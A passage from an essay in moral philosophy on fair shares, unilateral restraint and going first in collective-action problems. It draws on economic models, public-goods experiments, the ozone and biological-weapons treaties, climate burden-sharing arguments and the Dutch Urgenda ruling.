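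None of this follows when benefits add up. In the additive version, each measure gives every actor 1, so five measures produce 50 in total and ten produce 100. If the five willing actors take one measure each, they do half the good that full compliance would do, and each ends up 1 worse off than if nobody had acted. If they take two each, they do all of it and each ends up 2 worse off. If they stop at their fair share, the second half of the benefit is lost but the first is not endangered. Whether they should go on depends on what the second half is worth to the people who would receive it. If it would save lives, then on Stemplowska's argument they must take the extra measures as long as the burden stays reasonable. If it would only make ten comfortable actors slightly more comfortable, they may fairly stop at one each.

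### What this means for promoting and mimicking

A mimicking duty requires an agent to do her fair share and no more. If the critics of Murphy and Miller are right, this is often the wrong amount. When people are in dire need and each contribution helps, she may owe more. When so few others will contribute that fair shares alone won't reach a threshold, she should either join the willing in doing more than their fair shares or save her effort for something else. Fair shares are still useful for deciding who has shirked and who deserves compensation.

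Promotional duties need the same correction, since the ten campaigners who turned up may have to give more than one evening a month if the stakes are high. But promotion can also reduce the slack, by bringing in more people or making it harder to shirk. David Owen, whose work on refugees Stemplowska discusses, argues that states share a duty to set up ways of enforcing fair shares, and that if they fail, each may have to do more than its share in the meantime. Stemplowska thinks dire need is enough to explain the extra duty. On Owen's argument, an agent who complains about taking up the slack should also ask what she has done to prevent it.

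There is also a practical reason not to rely on a few people's extra effort for long. Brandstedt warns that people who do their share may lose the motivation to carry even their own burdens if they have to carry other people's too.

In the threshold example, the five willing actors have to organise before they act. An actor that takes 1.6 measures loses 9.6 if any of the other four backs out. If it counts only its own benefit, it must be more than 96 per cent sure that all four will follow. If it counts the benefit to all ten actors, it needs only a 9.6 per cent chance, but it would still do better to find out first. Each could commit to taking 1.6 measures on condition that the other four do the same.

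How much effort the five should spend on recruiting others depends on how much each can be required to pay. Suppose the limit is 8. The five can then raise 40, which pays for fewer than seven measures and protects nobody. With a sixth actor they could raise 48, exactly enough for eight measures, and the ten would be 52 better off in total. (If recruiting costs anything and the money comes out of the same 8 each, they need a seventh.) Until they find these partners, promotion should come first, because taking measures in the meantime achieves nothing.

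If each of the five can reasonably contribute 9.6, a sixth partner would only lower each share to 8. A sixth partner is worth seeking for fairness, but if the harm is close, the five should take the eight measures first and pursue the shirkers afterwards.

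## Does going first help or hinder an agreement?

Hourdequin defends restraint partly because she expects it to make others readier to cooperate. But it might also lead others to relax their own efforts, or leave whoever goes first with less to offer in negotiations. Economists have examined both possibilities in models and experiments, and in a few historical cases a state gave something up years before a treaty required it.

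### Why others may do less

*Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) models a country that cuts a shared pollutant by more than its own interests justify. Every country benefits from the total reduction but pays only for its own. Each further unit of reduction brings less benefit and costs more than the last, so a self-interested country stops cutting when the next unit would cost it more than it gains.

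Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, gave the model numbers so that they could test it in a laboratory. Their version has five countries. For four of them, another unit of reduction is worth 500 minus the total reduction so far by all five, and costs six times the country's own reduction so far. The fifth country benefits less. When all five are self-interested, the fifth cuts 30 units and the others cut 47 each, for a total of 218. If the fifth country comes to care more about the pollution and cuts 40, the others, still self-interested, cut 46 each, and the total rises to 224.

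1. If the others did not react, the total would be 228.
2. Another unit would then be worth only 272 to each of the other four, but at 47 units their cost of cutting one more is 282.
3. So each of them does a little less. At 46 units each, the total is 224, and another unit is worth 276 and costs 276.

The leader's ten extra units reduce pollution by only six because the other countries offset four. The best total for the group would be about 397, so unilateral restraint hardly helps. However, Hoel found that unilateral restraint raises the group's total welfare if the country with the least to gain from another unit leads. In the model, that country also has the lowest cost of cutting further, so it makes sense for it to do more.

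The predicted outcome is worse when a country acts first and in public. If the fifth country is self-interested and the others can see its choice before making their own, it would cut only about 18 units, because the others would then cut slightly more. The predicted total falls to 211.

The other countries do less only because each additional unit brings less benefit as the total grows. In the additive version of the ten-actor example, that benefit is constant, so nobody has a reason to do less when somebody else does more.

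### Giving away a bargaining chip

Hoel also considered what happens if countries negotiate after one of them has already cut. The country that went first is in a weaker bargaining position, and the countries may agree on a smaller total reduction than if it had waited.

A simple example, which is not Hoel's, shows how this can happen. Countries A and B each have four polluting plants. Closing a plant costs the country that owns it 6 and benefits each country by 4. Neither country gains by closing a plant on its own, but both gain by trading closures one for one. If all eight plants are open when talks begin, the countries can agree to close them all. If A closes two before the talks, it has only two left to trade, and a one-for-one deal brings the total closed to only six. A could push B to close three plants in return for A's last two, but not all four, because B would then gain nothing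 from the deal.

By the same reasoning, a country might keep a dirty plant open, or even build one, to have something to trade. *Unilateral Participation*, a review of such models by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, mentions one in which a country gains bargaining power by raising its emissions before the talks.

Hoel concluded that an environmental group might be unwise to press its government for unilateral cuts. But his model assumes that the other countries are purely self-interested, that they already know the costs and benefits, and that the leader's cut does not change these. As Sturm and Weimann point out, Hoel explicitly set aside whether one country's action might lead others to act similarly. Hourdequin could therefore accept all of Hoel's mathematics and still think he had left out the most important consideration.

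### When going first changes what others know or pay

*Unilateral actions* (Brandt 2003) models countries that do not know in advance what it will cost to cut pollution. Suppose the cost is much the same everywhere, and one country pays for research that shows the cost is low. Announcing the result would convince nobody, because the country would want others to cut more whatever the research found. Making a cut so large that it would make sense only if costs were low is more convincing. The other countries infer that their own costs are low too, and they cut more.

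The same act has the opposite effect if the countries' costs are unrelated. The others then learn only that the first country can cut cheaply, and they leave more of the work to it. A country in this position would rather the others believed its costs were high.

Brandt also describes a "curse" on the country that goes first. When several countries estimate how strongly others would respond to an emissions cut, the one with the highest estimate is the most likely to act, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. People who give up flying in the hope that their friends will copy them could be making the same mistake.

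Going first can lower other countries' costs as well as reveal them. For instance, Germany's subsidies for solar power helped make panels cheaper for everyone. Hoel and Rolf Golombek later studied this possibility in *Unilateral emission reductions when there are cross-country technology spillovers*. In the threshold version of the ten-actor example, if the first actor's experience halved the cost of a measure, a self-interested actor would take it only if its chance of being decisive were above 30 per cent, rather than 60.

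Even if a first measure has no effect on costs, it brings the threshold closer. Suppose one actor, Y, counts the benefit to the whole group, and each of the others takes the measure with probability 0.45. Before anyone has acted, Y's measure has a 4 per cent chance of being decisive, so its expected benefit is 4, which is less than its cost of 6. If another actor then irrevocably takes the measure, only six of the remaining eight have to act for Y's measure to be decisive. The chance rises to 7 per cent and the expected benefit to 7, so Y now has good reason to take the measure, although a purely self-interested actor would still hold back.

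### "I will if you will"

A party can also offer to restrain itself on the condition that others do the same. In 2015 David MacKay, Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft argued that climate negotiators should replace separate national pledges with a common "I will if you will" commitment, such as a minimum carbon price, which each country would adopt if the others did.

Suppose that each actor in the additive version of the ten-actor example can sign a promise to take the safety measure, and that the promise comes into force only if all ten sign. An actor that signs gains 4 if the other nine sign, and loses nothing if any of them refuses. An actor that refuses gets nothing either way. Signing can therefore help an actor and cannot hurt it, even if it cares only about itself.

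The drawback is that a single refusal defeats the promise. If each actor signs with probability 0.9, the chance that all ten do so is only 35 per cent. The chance that at least seven sign is about 99 per cent, and seven is the smallest number at which signatories benefit. But if the promise comes into force with seven signatures, the three outsiders gain more than the signatories. Every actor then has a reason to hope that others will sign instead, which may make each less likely to sign.

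Before the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, the European Union promised to cut its emissions to 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020 whatever other countries did, and to 30 per cent below if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It kept the 20 per cent target because it did not think those countries' efforts were comparable.

A conditional offer may also fail to convince anyone. A government that is sure others will refuse can promise almost anything, so its promise conveys no more than the free T-shirts in Lawford-Smith's example. The promise is more credible if parliament has already passed a law that will take effect once the others sign.

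### How people respond to a good example

Experiments can test whether people are as self-interested as Hoel assumed. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) divided 44 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the group gained but the contributor lost 0.6. The students filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three. Each table had a chance of determining real payments. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

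Half of the 44 students contributed more when the others contributed more. Thirteen contributed nothing, no matter how much the others contributed. Another six roughly matched the others' contributions up to ten tokens, then gave less as the others gave more.

People of the first kind are conditional co-operators, and a good example might persuade them to contribute. But only four students matched the others exactly, and most of the conditional co-operators gave somewhat less than the others did. If people who behave like this play repeatedly, each gives slightly less than the others gave in the last round, so contributions keep falling. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr suggest that this is why cooperation declines in almost all repeated games of this kind.

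A leader in this game can gain even if the others only partly match her contribution. She loses 0.6 by contributing an extra token and gains 0.4 for every token that others add in response, so she gains overall if the other three add more than half a token each. In the additive version of the ten-actor example, an actor that takes the measure first gains overall only if more than five others follow who would not otherwise have acted.

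Sturm and Weimann tested leadership with 120 economics students, who first attended an hour-long lesson on the theory. They played Hoel's game for ten rounds in groups of five. In 12 of the 24 groups, all members chose their cuts at the same time. In the other 12, one member chose first and the others could see the choice. Ten of these 12 leaders tried to set an example by cutting about as much as would have been best for the group. In three of their groups, everyone kept up cuts of this size until at least the second-to-last round. In the other seven, most followers took advantage of the leader.

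Sturm and Weimann conclude that leaders should not expect much from setting a good example. But their results also count against Hoel's model. The model predicted that having a leader would lower the total cut, whereas groups with a leader cut 297 and 282 units on average in the two versions of the game, while groups without one cut about 250 in both. Each average comes from only six groups, and the differences were not statistically significant. Followers cut more in groups whose leaders cut more, but this does not show that the leaders influenced them, because over ten rounds leaders could also react to their followers.

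Two meta-analyses, which draw on more evidence, are more favourable to going first. *Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) pooled the original data on 369 groups from 14 studies in which a randomly chosen member contributed first. Groups with a leader contributed significantly more than groups without one, and the difference persisted over time. *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023) found that followers contribute about 79 per cent as much as their leader on average. A leader therefore earns less than her followers, but usually no less than the average player in a group without a leader. Leadership works better when there are also rewards and punishments, and worse when the leader changes often.

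Most of these groups had three or four members who benefited equally from the shared project. But some governments have much more to lose from climate change than others. Yu and Kocher (2020) found that leadership had only a small effect in groups whose members benefited unequally.

### Voting for a binding scheme

A group can contribute more without getting any closer to a scheme. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) directly studied how schemes form, with 164 participants at the University of Amsterdam. Participants played 20 rounds in groups of four and received 20 points each round. Each point contributed to the shared project gave every group member 0.4 points in one version and 0.65 in the other. About half the participants played only this game. For the rest, each round had three stages.

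1. Each player said whether she was willing to join a scheme whose members must contribute all their points.
2. The willing players learned how many of them there were and voted on whether to set up the scheme. A single vote against was enough to stop it.
3. If they set it up, its members contributed everything and shared a small cost. Everyone else could contribute as much or as little as they liked.

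A player who says she is willing can still withdraw after seeing who else is willing, so the scheme works like a conditional commitment. Groups set up a scheme in 43 per cent of attempts when each point contributed paid 0.4 to each member, and in 61 per cent when it paid 0.65. At the lower return, the option of a scheme raised average contributions from 5.0 points to 10.6. At the higher return, contributions were already high, and the increase from 12.4 to 14.1 was not statistically significant.

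Most of the successful schemes included all four players. In the 0.4 version, if three players contribute and the fourth doesn't, each of the three earns about 23 points and the fourth earns 44. If nobody contributes, each player earns 20. Three self-interested players would therefore vote for the scheme, but many people would rather give up a gain than let someone else take advantage of them, and groups with three willing players rejected it about three times in four.

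A failed attempt to set up a scheme may also lower contributions. In the 0.65 version, players whose group had not set one up contributed 8.5 points on average, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option. This difference is only marginally significant, and the groups that failed may have been less cooperative from the start.

Agreement is much harder in larger groups. Detemple and Kosfeld's *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 308 students in groups of four, eight and twelve. A scheme that included a given fraction of the group was equally profitable for its members whatever the group's size. The results for groups of four largely matched the earlier ones. Groups of four formed a scheme in 39 per cent of rounds, groups of eight in 15 per cent and groups of twelve in 11 per cent.

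The larger groups failed partly because they almost never had everyone willing to join. When most but not all were willing, the unanimity rule stopped them. About a fifth of the players always voted against a scheme that left a few people out, though nearly all of them voted for schemes that included everyone. If a fifth of people vote this way, the chance that ten willing players include none of them is about 11 per cent. A promise that takes effect after a set number of signatures avoids this problem, because those who object can decline to sign without stopping the rest.

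These objectors make it harder to promote a scheme by going first. Unilateral restraint lets others benefit without contributing, which the objectors refuse to accept. Someone who goes first may convince them that she is sincere, but they will still want to know how the scheme will deal with everyone else.

### Aerosols and germ weapons

None of these experiments has one player sacrifice something first and the group then vote on a binding scheme. That sequence has occurred in international politics, although it is hard to tell what caused what.

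In 1978 the United States banned nearly all aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), four years after two chemists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 it signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. This sequence alone does not show that the ban led to the treaty.

The events of the nine years in between make this less certain. Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted aerosols at about the same time as the United States, but they were responding to the same scientific findings, so they may not have been following its example. The European Community, a much larger producer, agreed only to reduce its aerosol use by 30 per cent and to cap its production capacity. When international talks began, the countries that had banned aerosols proposed a worldwide ban. The Europeans, who had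 plenty of spare capacity, proposed a worldwide cap on capacity. Each side proposed a measure that would require a sacrifice from the other but little or nothing new from itself, and the convention they signed in 1985 contained no binding cuts.

Before 1987, scientists had also reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and large American producers had begun to support international limits, partly because they feared their own government would otherwise regulate them alone. The Protocol also gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out. The aerosol ban probably helped by showing that manufacturers could replace CFCs cheaply, at least in spray cans. It may also have made the threat of further American regulation credible.

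*A Climate of Disorder* (Maltais 2016) describes the United States as a "natural leader" on ozone, meaning a powerful state with its own incentives to bear the cost of cutting and to induce others to cooperate. If so, the same incentives may explain both the ban and the American push for a treaty, and the ban may have contributed little to the treaty. Maltais argues that climate change has no natural leader, because even the largest emitters need most of the world to cut emissions before they see large benefits.

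In the second case, the agreement followed the first move sooner. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks, without asking for anything in return. The Soviet Union had insisted that any treaty also cover chemical weapons. It dropped this demand in March 1971, and in April 1972 the two countries signed a convention banning biological weapons.

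The timing suggests Nixon's decision helped, and it certainly removed one obstacle, since a government still making the weapons could hardly have led a campaign to ban them. But Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons before Nixon acted, and relations between the superpowers were improving for other reasons. The United States also gave up little. American officials thought biological weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons, and that such cheap weapons would mainly help weaker states.

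The convention did not create an effective scheme. It provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in that programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the American renunciation. In Brandt's model, a sacrifice convinces others because they can see it and know how much was given up, but Soviet officials could not be sure that the American laboratories had really stopped work.

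Hoel's worry about bargaining applies here too, because the United States could no longer offer to give up its weapons in return for inspections. This probably did not matter, since the Soviet Union was refusing all intrusive inspections at the time.

### When is it worth going first?

In the example of the two countries with four plants each, closing a plant costs 6 and produces benefits of 8, so the countries together gain more the more plants they close. If A waits, they close all eight plants if negotiation succeeds and none if it fails. If A closes some plants first, it can trade only its remaining closures, one for one, for closures by the other country.

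The last two columns of the table show how likely an agreement must be, after A goes first, for A's move to produce more closures on average than waiting. One column is based on an assumed 60 per cent chance of agreement if A waits, and the other on a 30 per cent chance.

| Plants A closes first | Total closed if talks fail | Total closed if talks succeed | Chance needed (60% if A waits) | Chance needed (30% if A waits) |
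|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | Above 63% | Above 23% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | Above 70% | Above 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | Above 90% | Any |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Never better | Any |

When an agreement is fairly likely anyway, going first is worthwhile only if it makes the agreement even more likely, and a large first step must raise the chance far more than a small one. When an agreement is unlikely, going first is better even if it somewhat lowers the chance of one, and when negotiations are hopeless, A may as well do what good it can. Hoel's warning about bargaining therefore matters most when negotiations are going well.

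The warning no longer applies if the agreement gives A credit for what it has already done. Negotiators can do this by measuring each country's cuts from a date before any cuts began, as the 1997 Kyoto Protocol did by using 1990 emissions as its baseline. In the example, a successful negotiation would then result in all eight plants being closed, however many A had closed beforehand. A would lose nothing by starting early unless its restraint made B less willing to agree.

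Whether A's restraint makes B more willing to agree depends largely on B. It can help if B is a conditional co-operator who doubts A's sincerity, or if A's experience shows that closing plants is cheaper than B feared. It will probably not help if B is self-interested and already knows the costs, or if B is mainly concerned that a third country will stay out and benefit.

Bargaining power matters to a large state, but not to Anna, the emitter from the earlier example. No government will offer less at a climate summit because she has cut her emissions from 10 tonnes to 6. But hardly anyone will notice her cut. Based on the experiments, she has some reason to expect a response from a small group who can see what she does, such as her neighbours or colleagues, and much less reason to expect one from strangers. A large state can count on being noticed, so it has more to gain by going first, but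 also more bargaining power to lose. If it thinks a treaty is within reach, it can make a first cut large enough to be convincing and promise the rest of its cuts on condition that others join in.

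## What does an actor owe that could bear the cost alone?

A large state that acts first usually still needs others to follow, but some actors are rich, powerful or well placed enough that they might succeed alone. Such an actor cannot argue that its sacrifice would be wasted unless others joined in.

An actor that can bear a cost alone may still be unable to secure the result alone. A millionaire on Cripps's crowded bridge could easily afford to lose a day's work, but if she steps off alone, the bridge will still collapse. A builder with a crane on the bank could prop the bridge up by himself and save the children, but he might wreck the crane, a loss he could barely afford. An actor has a strong duty to finish the job alone only if it can do so and can also bear the cost.

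### Three kinds of collective good

A collective good is something that benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped provide it. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways individual efforts can combine to produce one.

- *Total effort.* The result depends on the sum of what everyone does, as with cuts in carbon dioxide.
- *Weakest contributor.* The result depends on whoever does least. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds the stretch of sea wall beside his own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch.
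- *Best single effort.* The result depends on whoever does most. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, only one of them has to hit it.

Suppose ten actors each make one unit of effort, and one of them raises its effort to nine. The total rises from 10 to 18 and the best effort from 1 to 9, but the weakest effort stays at 1.

When the result depends on total effort, one actor's sacrifice normally does some good, although Hoel's model predicts that others will partly offset it. One actor can secure the whole result only if it is large enough, and no state is large enough to stop climate change alone. If China, the largest emitter, stopped emitting tomorrow, about 70 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions would remain. The threshold version of the ten-actor example also depends on total effort, but nobody benefits until the total reaches eight measures.

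When everyone's protection depends on the weakest contributor, an actor achieves nothing by strengthening its own defences further. It has to strengthen the weakest contributor's defences, and money may be enough for that. Rich countries helped to pay for smallpox vaccination in poor ones, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. But foreign money could not end polio in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan for many years, because fighting and distrust kept vaccinators away from some children. The same can be true of restraint. If any one laboratory could release a deadly virus, the most careful laboratory cannot protect the world by becoming more careful. A leading AI developer that declines to build a dangerous system may be in the same position if a rival will build it.

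When the outcome depends only on the best single effort, one capable actor is enough, and further attempts are useful only as insurance. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. If only one country could deflect an asteroid heading for the Earth, it could hardly justify waiting for a treaty on sharing the cost. If two countries could do it, each might hope that the other would pay, so they should at least find out who is launching.

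An actor can also be too ready to act alone. One state could probably afford to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, but this might change the rainfall in countries that never agreed to it. On Kant's view, good intentions would not give that state the authority to choose a temperature for everyone else. It would need a scheme to decide whether anyone should act, even though it could pay for the spraying itself.

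### An actor that gains enough to pay

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a group sometimes gets a collective good without any scheme. If one member would benefit from the good by more than its entire cost, that member has a reason to supply it even if nobody else contributes. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged".

In the threshold version, eight measures cost 48 and produce benefits of 100. A self-interested actor would supply all eight only if it received more than 48 per cent of the benefits, but each of the ten actors receives only 10 per cent. Suppose instead that one actor received 55 and the other nine received 5 each. The large actor would pay 48 for a benefit of 55, a net gain of 7. None of the others would take even one measure, because it would cost 6 and the good is worth only 5 to each of them. If the actors paid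 in proportion to their benefits, the large one would owe 26.4, so it pays 21.6 on behalf of the rest. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small.

The United States was in this position as the "natural leader" on ozone. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that acting alone to cut ozone-depleting gases would bring Americans benefits of about $1.4 trillion, at a cost of about $21 billion.

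An actor like this has only a weak complaint about unfairness, since it ends up better off than if nobody had acted. But self-interest may not lead it to do enough. If the amount of the good can vary, an actor that counts only its own benefit will stop when the next unit would cost it more than that unit is worth to it. That unit might be worth far more to everyone else, but only a duty to others could require the actor to provide it.

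### Taking all eight measures

The case is harder when the actor would lose by acting. Suppose again that each of the ten agents gains 10 if the group reaches eight measures. Suppose also that nine of the agents will do nothing, and the tenth can take as many measures as it likes.

| Measures it takes | Its cost | Its net result | Gain to the other nine | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
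| 1 | 6 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| 7 | 42 | −42 | 0 | −42 |
| 8 | 48 | −38 | 90 | 52 |

Taking eight measures costs the actor 48 and gains it 10, so it loses 38 while the other nine gain 90 between them. Its cost is ten times its fair share of 4.8. If it could survive a cost of 42 but not 48, it would be very capable but could achieve nothing alone. It would need one partner to take the last measure, and that partner would gain 4 by doing so.

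The leader might also stop at seven measures deliberately, to make another actor share the burden. This is risky, because each of the nine others would rather that another of them took the last measure. If they cannot communicate, and each is equally likely to step forward, the only stable pattern for self-interested actors is that each takes the measure about 6 per cent of the time. There would then be a 56 per cent chance that nobody took it. The leader would do better to approach one of the nine before it starts.

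If nobody will help, whether the actor must take all eight depends on what the numbers represent. If they are sums of money and all ten actors are equally comfortable, it would be unreasonable to expect one of them to lose 38 so that the others can each gain 10. If the gains represent protection from disease or hunger, on Stemplowska's argument the actor must take all eight unless the burden would be unreasonable. An actor with 10,000 could not plausibly call the burden unreasonable, but an actor with 50 could.

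Repayment could remove the unfairness. If each of the other nine later paid 4.8, all ten would end up 5.2 ahead, just as they would under a fair scheme. But a self-interested actor would pay first only if it were at least about 88 per cent sure that all the others would repay it. It would be safer to get their promises beforehand, if there is enough time before the harm.

### The start-up costs of a treaty

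No state could prevent climate change alone, but several are rich enough to survive large early cuts in their emissions. Maltais argues in *Failing international climate politics and the fairness of going first* that these states must make such cuts, even though others will probably not reciprocate for years.

1. Conditions favoured a treaty on the ozone layer. A few countries and companies caused most of the damage, the heaviest polluters were themselves at risk, the benefits were fairly near and very certain, and substitutes were cheap. Climate change has none of these advantages.
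2. The obstacle that states can do most about quickly is the cost and uncertainty of low-carbon technology.
3. Economically powerful states are the most likely to keep investing in it, partly because they also want secure energy supplies and new industries.
4. So they should show that a country can prosper while its emissions fall rapidly, which would make an effective treaty politically possible.

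Maltais concedes that going first can be very expensive. He cites a 2009 modelling study that compared two ways of stabilising carbon dioxide. In one, every country began cutting emissions in 2012. In the other, the mostly rich countries of the OECD began then, Brazil, Russia, India and China joined in 2031, and the rest of the world joined in 2051. Starting alone doubled the OECD's projected costs for 2016, from about $100 billion to $200 billion, and raised those for 2051 from $500 billion to just under $800 billion. Countries that go first also risk that nobody will follow, and no institution can guarantee them credit for their early cuts when states later divide the burden.

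Maltais nevertheless denies that leadership requires more than a fair share. He separates the cost of running an effective scheme from the start-up cost of making one possible. For example, how much tax each citizen should pay is a different question from who should make sure a tax system exists. He thinks states can divide each cost fairly. To decide who owes the start-up costs, he uses David Miller's list of ways an agent can be connected to a problem, which include causing it, benefiting from it and being able to solve it. He concludes that the highly developed members of the G20 have the strongest connections and owe a fair share of the leadership, not whatever it takes to complete the transition.

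Other principles lead to much the same list. Bourban's *Mitigation Duties* explains that rich countries owe the most whether the cost falls on those who polluted, those who benefited or those who can pay. But the list can change over time. One index it describes combines past emissions with income. For 2010, the index assigned 29.4 per cent of the global effort to the United States, 26 per cent to the European Union and 5.1 per cent to China, but it projected that China's share would reach 21.8 per cent by 2030.

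A critic might reply that cooperation is difficult only because other states choose not to cooperate, so the burden of overcoming this is theirs. Maltais answers that this reasoning would undermine most political duties. People set up public institutions partly because too few would do their part without them, and even someone who would have done their part anyway has to help support those institutions. Maltais considers the view that this is unfair to be close to anarchism.

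This is a good defence of some start-up costs, but not of all the costs in the model's figures. Someone has to build the first low-carbon steelworks even if every state is willing to cooperate, so that cost is part of any scheme. Much of the OECD's extra $100 billion probably arises because other countries stay out and the OECD has to take up their slack with deeper, more expensive cuts. Maltais himself says that the scenario does not really represent leadership aimed at bringing other states in.

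Later events support Maltais's view of technology better than his choice of which states should lead. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent during the 2010s, as Chinese manufacturers greatly expanded production for the market that German subsidies had helped to create. But China was not one of the states he chose, and its motives were largely commercial. A strict treaty has not followed either, since the Paris Agreement still lets each country set its own target.

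### Making up for other states' failures

Maltais leaves open whether willing states must do the work of other states that ought to lead but don't. Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Bridging The Emissions Gap*, argues that they must, within the limits of their capacity. The United Nations Environment Programme had projected that annual emissions in 2020 would be 8 to 13 billion tonnes too high for a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C. She assumes that no single state could close this gap at an acceptable cost, but that several capable states could close it together. Each could cut its own emissions further or help other countries cut theirs.

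She first argues that a state may do less than its fair share if too few others will contribute for its own effort to matter, or if its refusal would push others into contributing fairly. She thinks neither excuse applied to the emissions gap, because every cut helps and refusing to act was more likely to prolong the delay than to end it. Japan, New Zealand, Norway and Australia, like the European Union, had made their higher targets conditional. Australia, for example, had promised a cut of 5 per cent from 2000 levels by 2020, and up to 25 per cent if other countries agreed to an ambitious deal. An unconditional cut by one important country might have persuaded others to adopt their higher targets, while each refusal gave them a reason to keep waiting.

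Her case for doing more than a fair share is that failing to close the gap would be irreversible and an injustice to the people whom climate change harms. If the shirkers could undo the damage by acting later, the willing could reasonably spend their time pressuring them instead. But later cuts cannot bring back a lost opportunity to limit warming, so the willing must either do the extra work or let the victims suffer. Any capable actor deciding whether to campaign or do the extra work itself can usefully ask whether the harm would be unjust and irreversible. States did not close the gap by 2020, but her argument applies to each later year in which further cuts would prevent lasting harm.

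The most obvious objection is that a state that does extra work unfairly falls behind those that do nothing. Schwenkenbecher replies that it would also fall behind by doing only its fair share, so this complaint would excuse every state as soon as one of them shirked. A more plausible objection is that willing states should not have to take on the duties of others. She agrees that this is unfair, but thinks fairness can be overridden when the danger is close and irreversible, provided that the unfairness to the willing states does not exceed the injustice to the victims. She also thinks that emitters cannot appeal to Murphy's limit, which applies only to beneficence.

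Like Karnein, she would address the unfairness through compensation. Shirkers might, for example, let the states that did their work cut emissions more slowly in later years, or help pay to protect those states from a warmer climate. She adds that powerful states are better able to recover what others owe them, so they have even less excuse for refusing. This is a good reason to expect more of a strong state than of a weak one with the same income, although other states may resist paying for help they never requested.

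In practice, the objection rarely matters, because few states do even their fair share. Bourban reports estimates from 2018 that the United States had pledged 16 to 24 per cent of its fair share, the European Union 21 to 23 per cent and Japan about 10 per cent. Schwenkenbecher quotes Henry Shue's observation that refusing to do more than one's share until others act is very different from refusing to do even one's share.

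### Competitors and citizens

A state that raises its energy prices may lose industry to states that do not. This can hurt its workers, and it can defeat the policy's purpose if the factories keep polluting elsewhere. Maltais describes critics in Sweden who say that such a small country should not risk its competitiveness when it has so little effect on the climate or on the major emitters. He answers that if Sweden will not be one of the leaders, it is hard to see which states will. This does not show that Swedish leadership would work, since his argument about technology relies on investment by powerful economies. A small state is more likely to succeed if it concentrates on something that others will copy, as Denmark did with wind turbines.

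The objection is stronger the more industry moves abroad. If a country cuts its emissions by 10 million tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 2 million as a result, it has still prevented 8 million. A state can also protect its producers. The European Union's carbon border charge, which began in 2026, requires importers of goods such as steel and cement to pay for the emissions from making them. The charge gives other countries a reason to put a price on carbon themselves, though some poorer exporting countries complain that it shifts part of Europe's burden onto them.

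A company has fewer ways to protect itself. If a careful firm goes bankrupt and a careless one takes over its customers, the careful firm has not survived the cost of its precautions or achieved the safety they were meant to provide.

A state's citizens bear its costs. Schwenkenbecher accepts that faster emissions cuts could raise energy prices and affect wages and jobs. By one estimate, a carbon-free energy supply for Australia's buildings and industry would have cost about 3 per cent of national income for ten years. But she expects cleaner air, technology exports and less dependence on oil and gas to recoup some of the money. She also points out that every state must eventually bring its emissions close to zero, so a state that takes up the slack is mostly paying earlier for cuts it would have to make anyway.

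A more basic reply draws on Maltais's view of states as instruments through which people fulfil their own duties of justice. If citizens owe something to the people they endanger, a government that pays it is not giving away money its citizens were entitled to keep. The government must still divide the cost fairly at home, because poor people in a rich country owe less than their average compatriot.

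The legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach argue that states sign only treaties that serve their own interests, so a feasible climate treaty has to benefit the major emitters. Bourban gives three replies. First, a government's unwillingness to pay may make a duty hard to enforce, but it does not show that there is no duty. Second, Posner and Weisbach's idea of feasibility is so narrow that they suggest rich countries might have to be paid, possibly even by Bangladesh. Third, states have already written principles of equity into the climate treaties. The third reply proves little, because governments often endorse principles that they are reluctant to pay for. The first is sound, but it doesn't help a negotiator who needs signatures. A state that acts alone doesn't need other states to sign, although its government still needs support at home.

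### How courts have treated small shares

Courts have had to decide whether a state may excuse itself on the grounds that its emissions are small or that others are not acting. The Dutch government had planned to cut emissions to 30 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020, but after 2011 it lowered the target to 20 per cent as part of a joint European effort. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, sued, and in 2015 a court in The Hague ordered a cut of at least 25 per cent. The government argued that the extra reduction would have no measurable effect on global temperatures and that the Netherlands could not solve the problem alone. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) rejected these arguments and upheld the order, for four main reasons.

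- The European Convention on Human Rights protects life and private and family life. It obliges a state to do its part against a serious danger to its residents, even if the danger is global.
- International law forbids states to harm one another, and a state that causes part of the damage is responsible for that part.
- If a state could defend itself by citing its small share or the inaction of others, any state could easily evade its responsibility. Rejecting this defence gives the best chance that all of them will contribute.
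- The world can emit only a limited further amount of greenhouse gas safely, and every cut leaves more of that amount available. The court concluded that "no reduction is negligible".

The third reason resembles a universalisation argument, but it works better in a court than as advice to a single agent. A court that accepts an excuse usually has to accept it from others in the same position, so it has good reason to ask what would happen if everyone used it. Dutch judges, however, cannot bind other states. The last reason applies only where contributions add up, as cuts in emissions do.

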